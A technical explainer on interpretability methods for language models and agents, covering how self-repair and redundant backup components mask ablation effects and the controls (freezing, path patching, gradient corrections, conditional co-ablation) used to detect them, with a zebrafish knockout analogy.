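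One of Mueller's remedies is to activate a component where it is normally inactive, as well as remove it where it is active. This can distinguish parallel redundancy from a minor part without finding E. In the invented example, researchers would insert C's signal on a prompt where neither C nor E sends its own. The score would rise by 2.3 if C can drive the reader alone, but by only 0.3 if C is a minor part. Mueller also recommends using varied prompts. For example, one neuron may respond to geography and another to politics, and both may help predict the name of a country. They look redundant on questions that mix the two subjects, but researchers can tell them apart using other questions.

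### Gene knockouts in zebrafish

Biologists face the same problem when they disable a gene and the animal looks normal. The encyclopedia's entry on underdetermination briefly notes that nobody can test what a gene does without making other assumptions, including some about what the other genes are doing. The review *Genotype to Phenotype* gives several explanations for why organisms withstand mutations, including redundant genes and regulatory networks that adjust. These two correspond roughly to parallel redundancy and compensation.

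Zebrafish researchers mainly disable a gene either by mutating it permanently (a knockout) or by temporarily blocking its product (a knockdown), usually by injecting the embryo with a synthetic molecule called a morpholino. When they disabled *egfl7*, a gene active in developing blood vessels, the knockdown embryos had severe vascular defects, but the mutants' vessels looked normal. Either the morpholino was doing unrelated damage, or the mutants were compensating for the missing gene.

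Rossi and colleagues (2015) compared mutant and knockdown animals. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) reports that only the mutants compensated for the lost gene. The mild effect in the mutants therefore didn't show that the gene was unimportant. In network terms, the knockdown resembles an ablation with later components frozen, because the animal loses the gene's product without the compensating response. The analogy is limited because a mutant compensates by changing the activity of other genes, whereas a language model compensates within a single run with fixed weights.

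Biologists tested the two explanations against each other in an experiment on another gene. In *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis*, knockdown again harmed blood vessels and mutants developed normally. The researchers then injected the morpholino used for the knockdown into mutants. If the morpholino was toxic, it should have harmed mutants as much as normal embryos, but if the harm came from losing the gene's product, mutants should have been less affected because they would already have adapted to the loss. The injected mutants grew significantly longer vessels than injected normal embryos, which supports compensation.

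Compensation isn't always the explanation, though. Several studies had found heart and vessel defects after a knockdown of the gene *klf2a*. In *klf2a sh317 Mutant Zebrafish Do Not Recapitulate Morpholino-Induced Vascular and Haematopoietic Phenotypes*, the mutants had no visible cardiovascular defects and grew into fertile adults. The paper raises the possibility that some of the earlier studies had described side effects of the morpholino. A side effect that weakens the heart would be especially misleading, because poor blood flow itself lowers the gene's activity. *Systematic genome editing of the genes on zebrafish Chromosome 1 by CRISPR/Cas9* reports that knockouts and knockdowns disagree often enough that assuming either explanation by default would be risky.

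*Epidermal growth factor-like domain 7 drives brain lymphatic endothelial cell development* examined a new *egfl7* mutant with no obvious defect in its blood vessels and found that certain lymphatic cells failed to form their usual loops in the brain. A researcher who looked only at blood vessels would have missed this. Similarly, an agent that still reaches the cheese after an ablation might fail at another task that uses the same circuit, such as returning to the cheese after a detour, because backups that cover the first task may not cover the second.

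## Can compensation be blocked or measured during the test?

Researchers can block compensation between components by freezing the later components at the outputs they had in the intact run. They can measure how much those components compensated by comparing a frozen ablation with an ordinary one. Other controls limit where an altered signal can go or change the value that replaces the ablated output.

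### Freezing

To freeze the later components, a researcher runs the model three times on the same prompt:

1. Run the intact model and record the output of every component, along with the final normalisation divisor.
2. Ablate the component under test and let everything after it respond. The change in the score is the total effect.
3. Ablate it again, but overwrite each later component's output with the recorded one and use the recorded divisor. The change in the score is now the direct effect.

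Compensation is the total effect minus the direct effect. For circuit C in the earlier compensation example, it is 2.7 − 1.0 = 1.7.

That figure is the net change across the later components, so it would still be 1.7 if one contributed 2.2 more and another, which depended on C, contributed 0.5 less. It also doesn't show whether the later components started adding to the output or stopped subtracting from it. To find out, the researcher has to compare each component's contribution in the first two runs, as McGrath and colleagues did layer by layer.

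A researcher can also freeze everything except the final normalisation, which tends to enlarge the remaining contributions when an ablation shortens the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda compared a run of this kind with one in which they froze the divisor too. For the head in the earlier example, which contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10.0, the results might look like this:

| What can respond to the ablation | Logit | Fall |
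|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.50 | 0.50 |
| The final normalisation | 9.69 | 0.31 |
| The final normalisation and all later components | 9.90 | 0.10 |

Normalisation restores 0.19 here, and the later components restore 0.21. These amounts depend somewhat on which of the two the researcher releases first, because the normalisation divisor also rescales whatever the later components add.

The mildest control freezes only the divisors and lets every component respond. It stops a researcher from mistaking rescaling for a response by a later head. Gong and colleagues used it to check how much of the backup heads' growing importance was real.

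A frozen network is in a state it never reaches by itself. The later components keep the outputs they had when C was working, but C's own output is missing from the stream. This matters little if the researcher freezes everything, because only a sum and a division remain to be computed. It matters more if some components are left unfrozen, since their input is then inconsistent. The problem resembles the spoofing that Li and Janson describe.

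### Components that work through others

Freezing all later components also hides any effect the ablated component has through them. This is a serious limitation if a goal circuit represents its target early in the network.

Suppose component T marks where the cheese is. A later component, R, uses the mark to choose a move and adds 2.0 to the score, or nothing if the mark is missing. Another component, E, adds 1.7, but only when T is ablated.

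| | R | E | Rest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact run | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| T ablated, nothing frozen | 0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| T ablated, R and E frozen | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| T ablated, only E frozen | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The fully frozen run makes T look useless, and the ordinary ablation makes it look minor. Only the last run shows that two thirds of the score depends on it. But setting up that run requires knowing that R relays the signal and E compensates for its loss, and in a real network one component might do both.

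Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) make the related point in *AtP* that a language model component can write directly to the next-token prediction only at the last token of the prompt. If a head marks the target at an earlier token, its direct effect is zero, even if later heads rely heavily on the mark.

### Path patching

Path patching changes a component's signal for one chosen receiver and leaves it unchanged for everything else. To test the path from T to R:

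1. Run the model on the original prompt and record every component's output.
2. Run it on a second prompt, in which the cheese is elsewhere, and record T's output.
3. Run the original prompt again. In R's input only, subtract T's original output and add the one from the second prompt.
4. Let R compute its new output, pass that on, and measure the score.

The change in the score measures how much T influences the behaviour through R. E still receives T's original signal, so it doesn't respond to the change unless it also reads R, in which case the researcher can freeze E. If changing only what R receives from T lowers the score by 2.0, but changing what every component receives from T lowers it by only 0.3, then T's other paths offset 1.7 of the drop.

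Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the name-mover heads, with the final logits as the receiver. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* used the same idea to hide the retrieval heads' output from only the backup heads.

Path patching takes more compute as the paths get longer. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares interventions on a node (one component's output, for all receivers), on an edge (one component's output, for one receiver) and on a complete path from input to output. The number of complete paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through any one of 12 heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and about 95 quadrillion paths. There are far fewer edges, but a large model can still have billions of them,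 and each one needs its own run.

### Gradient scores and cancelling effects

Even nodes can be too numerous to test one at a time. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion in a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model if each neuron at each position of a 1,024-token prompt is a separate node. Attribution patching, or AtP, estimates all of their effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates gradients. A component's gradient is the rate at which the score changes as its output changes slightly:

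estimated effect = (replacement output − original output) · gradient

The gradient includes every path from the component to the score, so the estimate adds the direct effect to the effects through later components. If these nearly cancel, a small error in either can bring the estimated total close to zero. Suppose C's direct effect is −2.0 and E's response is +1.7, so the total effect is −0.3. If the gradient overstates E's response by 17%, the estimate becomes −2.0 + 1.99, or −0.01. C then drops far down the ranking, and a researcher who tests only the top components will miss it.

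Kramár and colleagues correct for this with GradDrop. They repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero, which has the same effect on the estimate as freezing the layer. They then average the absolute values of the estimates so that positive and negative ones can't cancel.

In a four-layer model with C in the first layer and E in the third, dropping the third layer gives an estimate of −2.0. Dropping the second or fourth still gives −0.01, and dropping C's own layer gives zero. GradDrop adds the absolute values of these estimates and divides by three, one less than the number of layers. This raises C's score to 0.67, 67 times as large as before. With 32 layers the score is only about 0.07, because only dropping E's layer reveals the effect and the other estimates dilute it. The score is useful for deciding what to test, but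 it doesn't measure how much C contributes.

AtP* combines GradDrop with a second correction, for attention weights close to 0 or 1. A small change in a query or key barely changes these weights, so the gradient is close to zero even if fully replacing the query or key would change them a lot. AtP* calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for later steps.

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain AtP found the most important components with less compute than the non-gradient methods they tried, and AtP* missed fewer of them. On a factual prompt in the largest model, GradDrop greatly improved the rank of the three most important neurons that AtP had missed. Two of these had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would produce. The third had no direct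 effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

GradDrop adds a backward pass for every layer, or about half as many if the researcher reuses intermediate results. It also helps less when results are averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues recommend it mainly for single pairs of prompts.

A more basic limitation is that AtP* estimates the result of an ordinary ablation. In the example that result is 0.3, so even a perfect estimate would make C look minor if compensation hides most of its contribution. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect GradDrop to help somewhat because one of its estimates leaves out the compensating layer.

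### Estimating what a joint removal would do

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* instead changes the backward pass to estimate what would happen if several interacting parts changed together. Its method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), was a response to self-repair inside attention heads.

Suppose a head gives two positions a weight of 0.5 each, and a third position almost none. The first two hold the value 1 and the third holds 0, so the output is 1. Lowering the score of either leading position shifts weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. Lowering both shifts weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. The gradient for each score reflects only the single change:

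gradient for score j = weight j × sum over other positions k of [weight k × (effect of weight j − effect of weight k)]

The two leading positions have the same effect, so the difference between their effects is zero, and the third has almost no weight. GIM recalculates the weights in the backward pass as though the head spread its attention more evenly. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the gradient for a leading position becomes 0.4 × 0.2 × (1 − 0), or 0.08, so the position no longer looks irrelevant.

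GIM also treats the normalisation divisors as constants. A third change corrects double counting where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If an input of 3 produces factors of 12 and 15, their product is 180, and setting the input to zero removes 180. The ordinary gradient estimate is 360 because it counts the input once through each factor. GIM therefore halves the gradient.

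The paper tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1 8B. On the benchmark's score for how well circuits perform relative to the whole model, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier gradient method that the paper ran on every task, 0.93 for plain attribution patching on edges, and 0.27 for random choice. On the name task, actually patching each edge scored slightly higher than GIM in GPT-2 (2.30 to 2.24) but much lower in a Qwen model (1.21 to 2.02).

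A score above 1 means the circuits outperform the whole model, for example because they leave out components that oppose the right answer. Outperforming the model is a strange goal for an account of how the model works. On the benchmark's other score, which measures how far the circuits depart from the model's performance, GIM did only about as well as the earlier method.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from correcting self-repair in attention. The paper removed each change in turn, on a task that needs less compute because the method ranks input words instead of components. For Gemma 2B on yes-or-no questions, the main score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the attention correction, to 0.37 without the constant divisors and to 0.09 without the halving. In a few other cases, removing the attention correction slightly improved the score.

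GIM assumes that any disturbance affects all the interacting attention scores at once, an assumption the paper calls naive. It also corrects for redundancy only within an attention head, so it could still miss two separate heads that supply the same signal.

### Choosing the replacement value

Freezing controls how later components respond, but the value that replaces the ablated output can also distort the test. Li and Janson's method, optimal ablation, replaces the output with the least harmful constant they can find. They start from the component's average output and adjust it by gradient descent to bring the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's.

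By this measure, optimal ablation never does more damage than zero, mean or resample ablation. Zero and the mean are constants, and resampling amounts to drawing a constant at random, so none of the three can do less damage on average than the best constant, which optimal ablation uses.

The choice of ablation method matters for whole circuits too. Li and Janson tested 1,000-edge circuits for the Mary-and-John task by ablating everything outside them. With optimal ablation, the best circuit's predictions differed from the model's by 62% less than with mean ablation and 88% less than with resampling. Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit also compared much better with the alternatives under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error than theirs, whereas under the other methods, smaller circuits had about 85% less.

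Optimal ablation is most useful when removing a component ends a behaviour, because the researcher can then check that false information from the replacement value wasn't the cause. It helps much less when the behaviour survives. The method searches for the least harmful constant while later components are free to respond, so it tends to favour values that let them compensate. A behaviour that survived mean ablation will therefore usually survive optimal ablation too. After a failed ablation, a replacement that researchers have confirmed carries no signal, or the opposite signal, is more informative.

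The search also takes time, and the researcher has to repeat it for each set of components, because the best constant for one component depends on which others are removed. That rules out circuit-finding methods that remove edges one by one, so Li and Janson devised a method that learns the constants and the circuit together. In the benchmark that tested GIM, their method scored 0.97 on the name task in GPT-2, well below GIM's 2.24. But the benchmark used outputs from contrasting prompts as replacements, so the score is weak evidence about optimal ablation itself.

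### How much circuit scores depend on the method

Researchers can also reverse the test and ablate everything outside the circuit, so that the circuit has to produce the behaviour without compensation from the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87% of the model's margin in such a test.

Miller and colleagues found that this figure depends heavily on seemingly minor choices. The original test used mean ablation of nodes and treated only certain token positions as part of the circuit. Ablating edges instead, which matches the proposed circuit more closely, raised the median score well above 100%. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ignoring token positions also lowered the scores. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

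Even the order of the arithmetic changed the score. Averaging the margins before taking a percentage gave a lower figure than taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging. Scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The average can therefore be close to 100% even when the circuit fails badly on some prompts and overshoots on others.

Not all of these differences come from error. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny, hand-built transformer that calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its edges carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge counts as part of the circuit. Resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the edge can be left out. Earlier researchers had searched for the circuit by resampling but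 compared the results with the zero-ablation circuit, so they concluded that three search methods had partly failed. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both steps, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

A claim that a circuit carries a goal is incomplete unless it specifies the type of ablation, because resampling would not remove a drive towards cheese that is constant across inputs.

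### Patching through an inactive pathway

Patching, which replaces a signal with its value from another prompt, can also produce false positives. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this happens when researchers patch only one direction within a component's output. Researchers might patch a single direction because a model often seems to store a feature, such as which name came first, along a particular direction instead of in a whole head or neuron.

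Consider an activation with two parts. The "disconnected" part differs between prompts A and B, but nothing later in the model reads it. The "dormant" part can change the answer, but it is zero on both prompts. A researcher patches B along the direction that mixes the two parts equally:

| | Disconnected part | Dormant part | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 0 | |
| Prompt B | −1 | 0 | |
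| B with A's whole activation | 1 | 0 | No |
| B patched along the mixed direction | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Patching along either part separately also changes nothing. The mixed direction works because the disconnected part differs between the prompts, and the patch turns half of that difference into activity in the dormant part. The model then gives the expected answer, but by a route it didn't use on either prompt.

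Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small using distributed alignment search, which looks for directions whose replacement changes the answer as intended. The direction seemed to encode the positions of the names, although the layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They found similar directions in experiments on factual recall, which may explain why researchers can change a fact by editing weights that don't appear to store it.

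Makelov and colleagues also give another interpretation of the same arithmetic. The component could contain two directions that both carry the feature but normally cancel each other's effects, with the patch changing only one of them. They think this is unlikely as a general explanation, because their results suggest that directions that produce this patching effect exist in almost every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature.

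In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion". They argue that the definition is too broad because it can cover intuitive and desirable explanations, including ones that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. They attribute the cases found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but still credit the examples with advancing the field.

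The objection to the definition has some force, because opposing signals often cancel between components, and a patch that separates them could reveal something real. But it doesn't change the arithmetic. A successful patch along one direction shows that the direction can steer the model, but further evidence is needed to show that the intact model uses it. Makelov and colleagues provided such evidence when they found another direction for the same name positions and traced its role through the known circuit. They also argue that patching directions in the residual stream is less prone to the problem than patching inside an MLP layer.

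### The order of the controls

When the behaviour persists after an ablation, it makes sense to start with the controls that are easiest to run and those that could make the others unnecessary.

1. Check how much of the signal the replacement left in place. If a substantial part remains, repeat the ablation with a better value before looking for compensation.
2. Freeze all later components and the divisor. If the score now falls by about as much as the claim implies, release the divisor and then the components to see how much each restores.
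3. If the frozen score barely falls, test whether the circuit works through later components. Corrected gradient scores can suggest which receivers to try, and path patching can confirm them.
4. Freeze only the suspected compensators, leaving the relays free, and use prompts that played no part in choosing them.
5. Repeat the main comparison with another kind of replacement. For resampling, average over several substitutes, because McGrath and colleagues found that the result varied considerably from one to another.
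6. If the circuit still seems to have little effect, remove it together with other candidates, since freezing can't reveal parallel redundancy.

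## Can hidden backup components be found?

Removing components one at a time can't reveal a backup that matters only when another component is missing. Suppose components A and B both send signals to a later component that can add 2.0 to the score, and the rest of the model adds 1.0. The three components form an OR gate if either signal is enough to add the full 2.0, an AND gate if both signals are required, and an ADDER gate if each signal adds 1.0 by itself.

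| Removed | Score, OR | Score, AND | Score, ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| A | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| A and B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum of the two single losses | 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Joint loss | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the OR gate, removing A or B alone doesn't change the score, so each looks like a component that does nothing. Only joint ablation, which removes both at once, shows that 2.0 of the score depends on them.

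### Noising and denoising

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses these three gates to explain why circuit searches miss redundant parts. Most searches use "noising", which is resample ablation with a second prompt chosen to lack the relevant information. In "denoising", the researcher instead runs the model on the second prompt and restores one component's output from the original prompt.

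In the table, denoising starts from the row where A and B are both missing. Restoring A raises the score to 3.0 in the OR gate and to 2.0 in the ADDER gate, but leaves it at 1.0 in the AND gate. Noising therefore misses OR gates, denoising misses AND gates, and both detect ADDER gates.

Some searches permanently discard components as they go, so they find only one of the two components in an OR gate. Removing A first changes nothing, so the search discards it. Removing B then changes the output, so the search keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A instead.

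Chen and colleagues search for connections by noising and by denoising, then compare the results. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. In GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, removing one connection of a supposed OR gate changed little, as expected. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role, while AND gates typically joined heads with different roles.

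The accuracy of the labels depends on how well the two searches match. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, some ADDER connections get the wrong label, so Chen and colleagues assume that the searches match when they keep equal numbers of connections. The proportions of the three gates also depended on the search method, so they are weak evidence about the model itself.

Denoising can also miss backups because it restores the output that a component had in the intact run. If a backup sends its signal only after the main component fails, that output doesn't contain the signal, so restoring it doesn't reveal the backup.

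### Interaction effects

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, turn the difference between the two tests into a measurement:

interaction = effect of noising − effect of denoising

The interaction for A is −2.0 in the OR gate, +2.0 in the AND gate and zero in the ADDER gate. In GPT-2 small, restoring the strongest name-mover head raised the margin by 2.58, but removing it lowered the margin by only 0.29, so its interaction was about −2.28. An ordinary ablation would have understated the head's potential contribution by nearly 90%.

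The second prompt has to differ enough from the first. When the second prompt contained three unrelated names, the two tests ranked GPT-2 small's heads quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.51. When the only change was swapping the two names, the correlation was 0.92 and the interactions were much smaller. A researcher who used only the swapped names could easily miss the redundancy.

A head's interaction shows that its effect depends on the rest of the model, but not on which part. To find the part, the researcher removes two components, or two groups, together:

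cross-interaction = joint loss − loss from the first alone − loss from the second alone

Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated this for the name-movers and each backup head. One backup's effect on the margin grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name-movers were removed. Another had lowered the margin by 0.36 before the removal and raised it by 0.24 afterward.

But three of the four backups that most resemble name-movers changed by at most 0.02. They contribute about the same amount with or without the name-movers, so in this experiment they behave like parts of an ADDER gate. This is expected for one of them, the tenth-layer backup that no name-mover's output can reach. The published list of eight backups therefore seems to include both heads that compensate and heads that only do similar work, which matters for any method that researchers score against that list.

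### The completeness test

Wang and colleagues' completeness test uses joint removals to check whether a circuit responds to losing a set of components, K, as the full model does:

gap = |score of the circuit without K − score of the model without K|

The circuit is complete if the gap is small for every possible K. Suppose a researcher's circuit for the OR example includes A but not B. Removing A lowers the circuit's score to 1.0 but leaves the model's at 3.0, and the gap of 2.0 shows that the circuit is missing something.

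A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, so researchers can test only a sample. Chen and colleagues note that some later work avoids sampling by removing the whole circuit from the model and measuring how far performance falls. This takes only one experiment, but a circuit can pass just because it is large. Neither test identifies which components are missing from the circuit.

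### How conditional co-ablation works

Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation to identify them. The researcher supplies a primary set, such as the three name-movers, and the method looks for components that matter more once that set is gone. For each candidate:

1. Remove the candidate from the intact model and record how the logits of all tokens change.
2. Remove the primary set and record the new logits.
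3. Remove the candidate as well and record the further change.
4. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

score = size of the candidate's effect without the primary set − size of its effect with the primary set

To measure the size of a change, Gong and colleagues take its variance across tokens and weight each token by its probability in the intact model:

size = sum over tokens of [probability × (change in logit − average change)²]

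The average change uses the same weights. Subtracting it removes any shift that affects all logits equally, which wouldn't change the model's predictions. The researcher then averages the result over prompts. The calculation doesn't require knowing the right answer.

Suppose A in the OR gate is the primary set, and the right token has a probability of 0.8 in the intact model. Removing B has no effect while A is present, but once A is gone, removing B lowers the right token's logit by 2.0 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The size of that effect is 0.8 × 0.2 × 2.0², or 0.64, which is B's score. An irrelevant component scores zero, and so does a component that matters equally with or without A, because the method measures only growth in importance.

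The compute needed grows in proportion to the number of candidates. GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the name-movers. Testing each one takes two runs, and removing the name-movers alone takes one more, for a total of 283 runs of the prompt set plus the intact run. With 48 prompts on a single GPU, scoring took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

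### Why the intact model can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that the second state is sometimes necessary by constructing a model with a backup b and an irrelevant component n. Both have an activation of 1, and ablation sets it to 0. The primary set supplies a signal q, which is 1 when the set is present and 0 when it is removed. The model's output depends on

q + (1 − q) × b

While q is 1, this expression equals 1 whatever b is, so removing b changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to b, 1 − q, is zero. The same holds for n, which doesn't appear in the expression. Any score based on activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must therefore rank b and n equally. Once q is 0, the expression equals b, so removing b eliminates the whole signal, while removing n still changes nothing.

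The proof covers only information about one component at a time, so relations between components in the intact model, such as which heads tend to be active together, might still reveal a backup. The proof also assumes that backups are perfectly dormant, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that removal releases a response the model already had.

A second proof shows that when the primary set has several members, the method measures the sum of a candidate's interactions with every possible subgroup of that set. This sum equals the change in the candidate's effect after the primary set is removed. The interaction of a group is the part of its joint effect that its smaller subgroups don't account for. With three name-movers, the sum includes seven interactions. Three involve one name-mover, three involve two, and one involves all three.

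The larger groups can matter. Suppose a third component, D, also feeds the OR gate, so any one of A, B and D is enough. Removing any two has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is zero, but removing all three causes a drop of 2.0. A researcher who tested every pair would find no redundancy, while one who took A and B as the primary set would find D immediately.

This decomposition holds algebraically for any model, so it isn't evidence that models contain backups. The method also measures only the sum of the interactions, in which opposite effects can cancel.

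### Results on GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the Mary-and-John task by checking how highly it ranked the eight published backup heads. Their main measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The figures below come from the September 2026 version of their paper and differ from those in earlier versions.

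| How the eight heads were chosen | AUC of the ranking | Loss in margin when frozen | Incompleteness after adding them | Distance from the published backups' removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Effect after removal only | 0.758 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Corrected gradient score, intact model | 0.665 | 1.36 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| Active together with the name-movers, intact model | 0.93 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
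| At random | about 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| Published backups | | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 |

Conditional co-ablation achieved an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution score from the intact model. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal gave 0.758, so much of the improvement comes from subtracting the importance a head already had. Despite the high AUC, only four of the top eight heads and about six of the top twenty were published backups. Some of the other highly ranked heads may be real compensators that the published list omits, and some heads on the list may not be compensators.

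The intact model also contained more information about the backups than the score of 0.665 indicates. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name-movers gave 0.93 without removing anything. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the ranking relies on a relation between components. Researchers can therefore get a good list of candidates with less effort, although they still need to know which heads are the name-movers.

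To test whether the chosen heads compensate, Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers and froze the chosen heads at their intact outputs. Freezing the heads found by conditional co-ablation lowered the margin by a further 0.90, and freezing the published backups lowered it by a further 0.57. Freezing the heads with the highest gradient scores lowered it by 1.36, although none of them was a published backup, so a larger drop doesn't mean a better choice of heads. Some of these heads may normally suppress the right name, and freezing them would keep that suppression at full strength.

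Gong and colleagues tested completeness with only one set K, the name-movers. The circuit without backups had a gap of 0.47. Adding the eight heads from conditional co-ablation reduced it to 0.24, slightly below the published circuit's 0.30. But adding the heads with the largest effects after the name-movers were removed reduced it to 0.18, even though only one of them was a published backup. A circuit can therefore have a small gap without containing the right heads.

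The last column gives the average difference in margin between removing the name-movers together with the chosen heads and removing them together with the published backups. Gong and colleagues call 0.99 a close match, but eight random heads gave 1.24, and removing the name-movers with the published backups lowers the margin by only 1.30 in total. The match is better on the whole distribution of next-token predictions, where the distance was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

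### Evidence from other circuits and models

No published list of backups exists outside this circuit, so Gong and colleagues checked the method by removing a primary set, then freezing one head at a time and measuring how much of the repair disappeared. They did this for four primary sets with three prompt templates each. The rank correlation between the method's ranking and the measured repair was above zero in 11 of the 12 cases.

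The agreement was weak, with an average correlation of 0.123 (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.201), where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was about 0.20 for the name-movers and for the induction heads, but only 0.03 for the heads that detect repeated tokens. A ranking this loose can help narrow the search, but it isn't enough to identify which head compensated.

In tests on eight other models, removing induction heads together with the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing them together with random heads. However, the method showed no clear advantage over gradient scores from the intact model. Averaged over model families, the damage was 6.70 times that of random heads for conditional co-ablation and 6.86 times for the corrected gradient score. Without Qwen, which had by far the largest ratio, the average for conditional co-ablation falls to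 3.55.

Redundancy also appears in very small models. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained four-layer transformers to sort lists of numbers and tested them on lists longer than those in training. Some components had large gradients but seemed unimportant when removed alone. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 43.8.

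Ye overstates the redundancy by describing the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict. That ratio divides the joint loss by the average single loss instead of the sum, so even two fully independent components would give a ratio of two. The joint loss also varied from 10 to 73 points across ten trained models. In one model it was 14 points when the average single loss was 9, which is no sign of redundancy. The average result still shows why a component with a large gradient and a small ablation effect shouldn't be dismissed, since it may be one of several that compensate for each other's removal.

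### Can joint ablation confirm any claim?

A researcher could remove a supposed goal circuit and find that the behaviour survives. If removing ten more heads then stops the behaviour, the researcher could call those heads the backups. But removing enough of a network ends any behaviour, so this procedure could appear to support any claim about where the goal is located.

Removing more components doesn't always cause a larger loss. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the margin when the circuit is present and lower it when the circuit is absent. So a large loss may partly reflect what the remaining components do, and its size alone is poor evidence that the removed components carried the behaviour.

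Gong and colleagues' results show the same danger. When they removed the name-movers and the eight heads with the highest gradient scores, the model preferred the right name in only 18% of cases, compared with 71% when they removed the name-movers and the published backups. If we identified backups by which removal did the most damage, we would choose those eight heads, none of which is a published backup.

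A better comparison uses control sets that closely match the tested set. To check that their method responds to the name-movers in particular, Gong and colleagues selected, from 5,000 random sets of three heads, the 16 that best matched the name-movers in damage to the margin, total change in the output and depth. When they used these as the primary set, the AUC for the backups averaged about 0.40 on new prompts, compared with about 0.94 when they used the name-movers. Similar damage elsewhere therefore doesn't expose the same heads.

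Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, applies such controls to groups of heads found by a search. The search clusters heads that are active together, and the "closure test" ablates a cluster and compares the damage with that from ablating matched random groups. Clusters passed the test in two models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B. In OLMoE, which routes each token through only some of its subnetworks, the clustering was statistically well above chance, but ablating the group improved the model's predictions. Xu concludes that joint activity is grounds for proposing a circuit but can't confirm one.

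Unrelated tasks provide another control, because a joint removal that damages the whole network would also hurt performance on those tasks. Gong and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. The change was 0.14 for the heads found by conditional co-ablation and 0.09 for the published backups, compared with 0.24 for random heads and 0.47 for the heads with the largest effects after the removal.

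These controls address the objection that ablation caused general damage. But even if removing both sets of components selectively ends a behaviour, the second set may not have carried the same goal. An agent without its cheese circuit might still reach the cheese by heading for the corner where the cheese usually lies. Also removing the components that drive it to the corner would then selectively end the behaviour, and the joint loss would exceed the sum of the losses from removing each set alone. The researcher would have found a second way of reaching the cheese rather than a second copy of the goal. To check for this, the researcher could remove only the cheese circuit, move the cheese out of the corner, and see whether the agent still heads for the corner.

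### What the search can still miss

Conditional co-ablation needs a primary set, and finding one is a separate problem. The set can be incomplete, since a single name-mover gave an AUC of 0.94, but including unrelated heads lowers the AUC. Adding one unrelated head to the three name-movers lowered it to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

This is a problem when the primary set is itself in dispute. If the supposed goal circuit has nothing to do with the goal, the method will still rank every other component and produce a top candidate. Without a published list of backups, the researcher has to test the top candidates by freezing them on new prompts and comparing them with matched controls.

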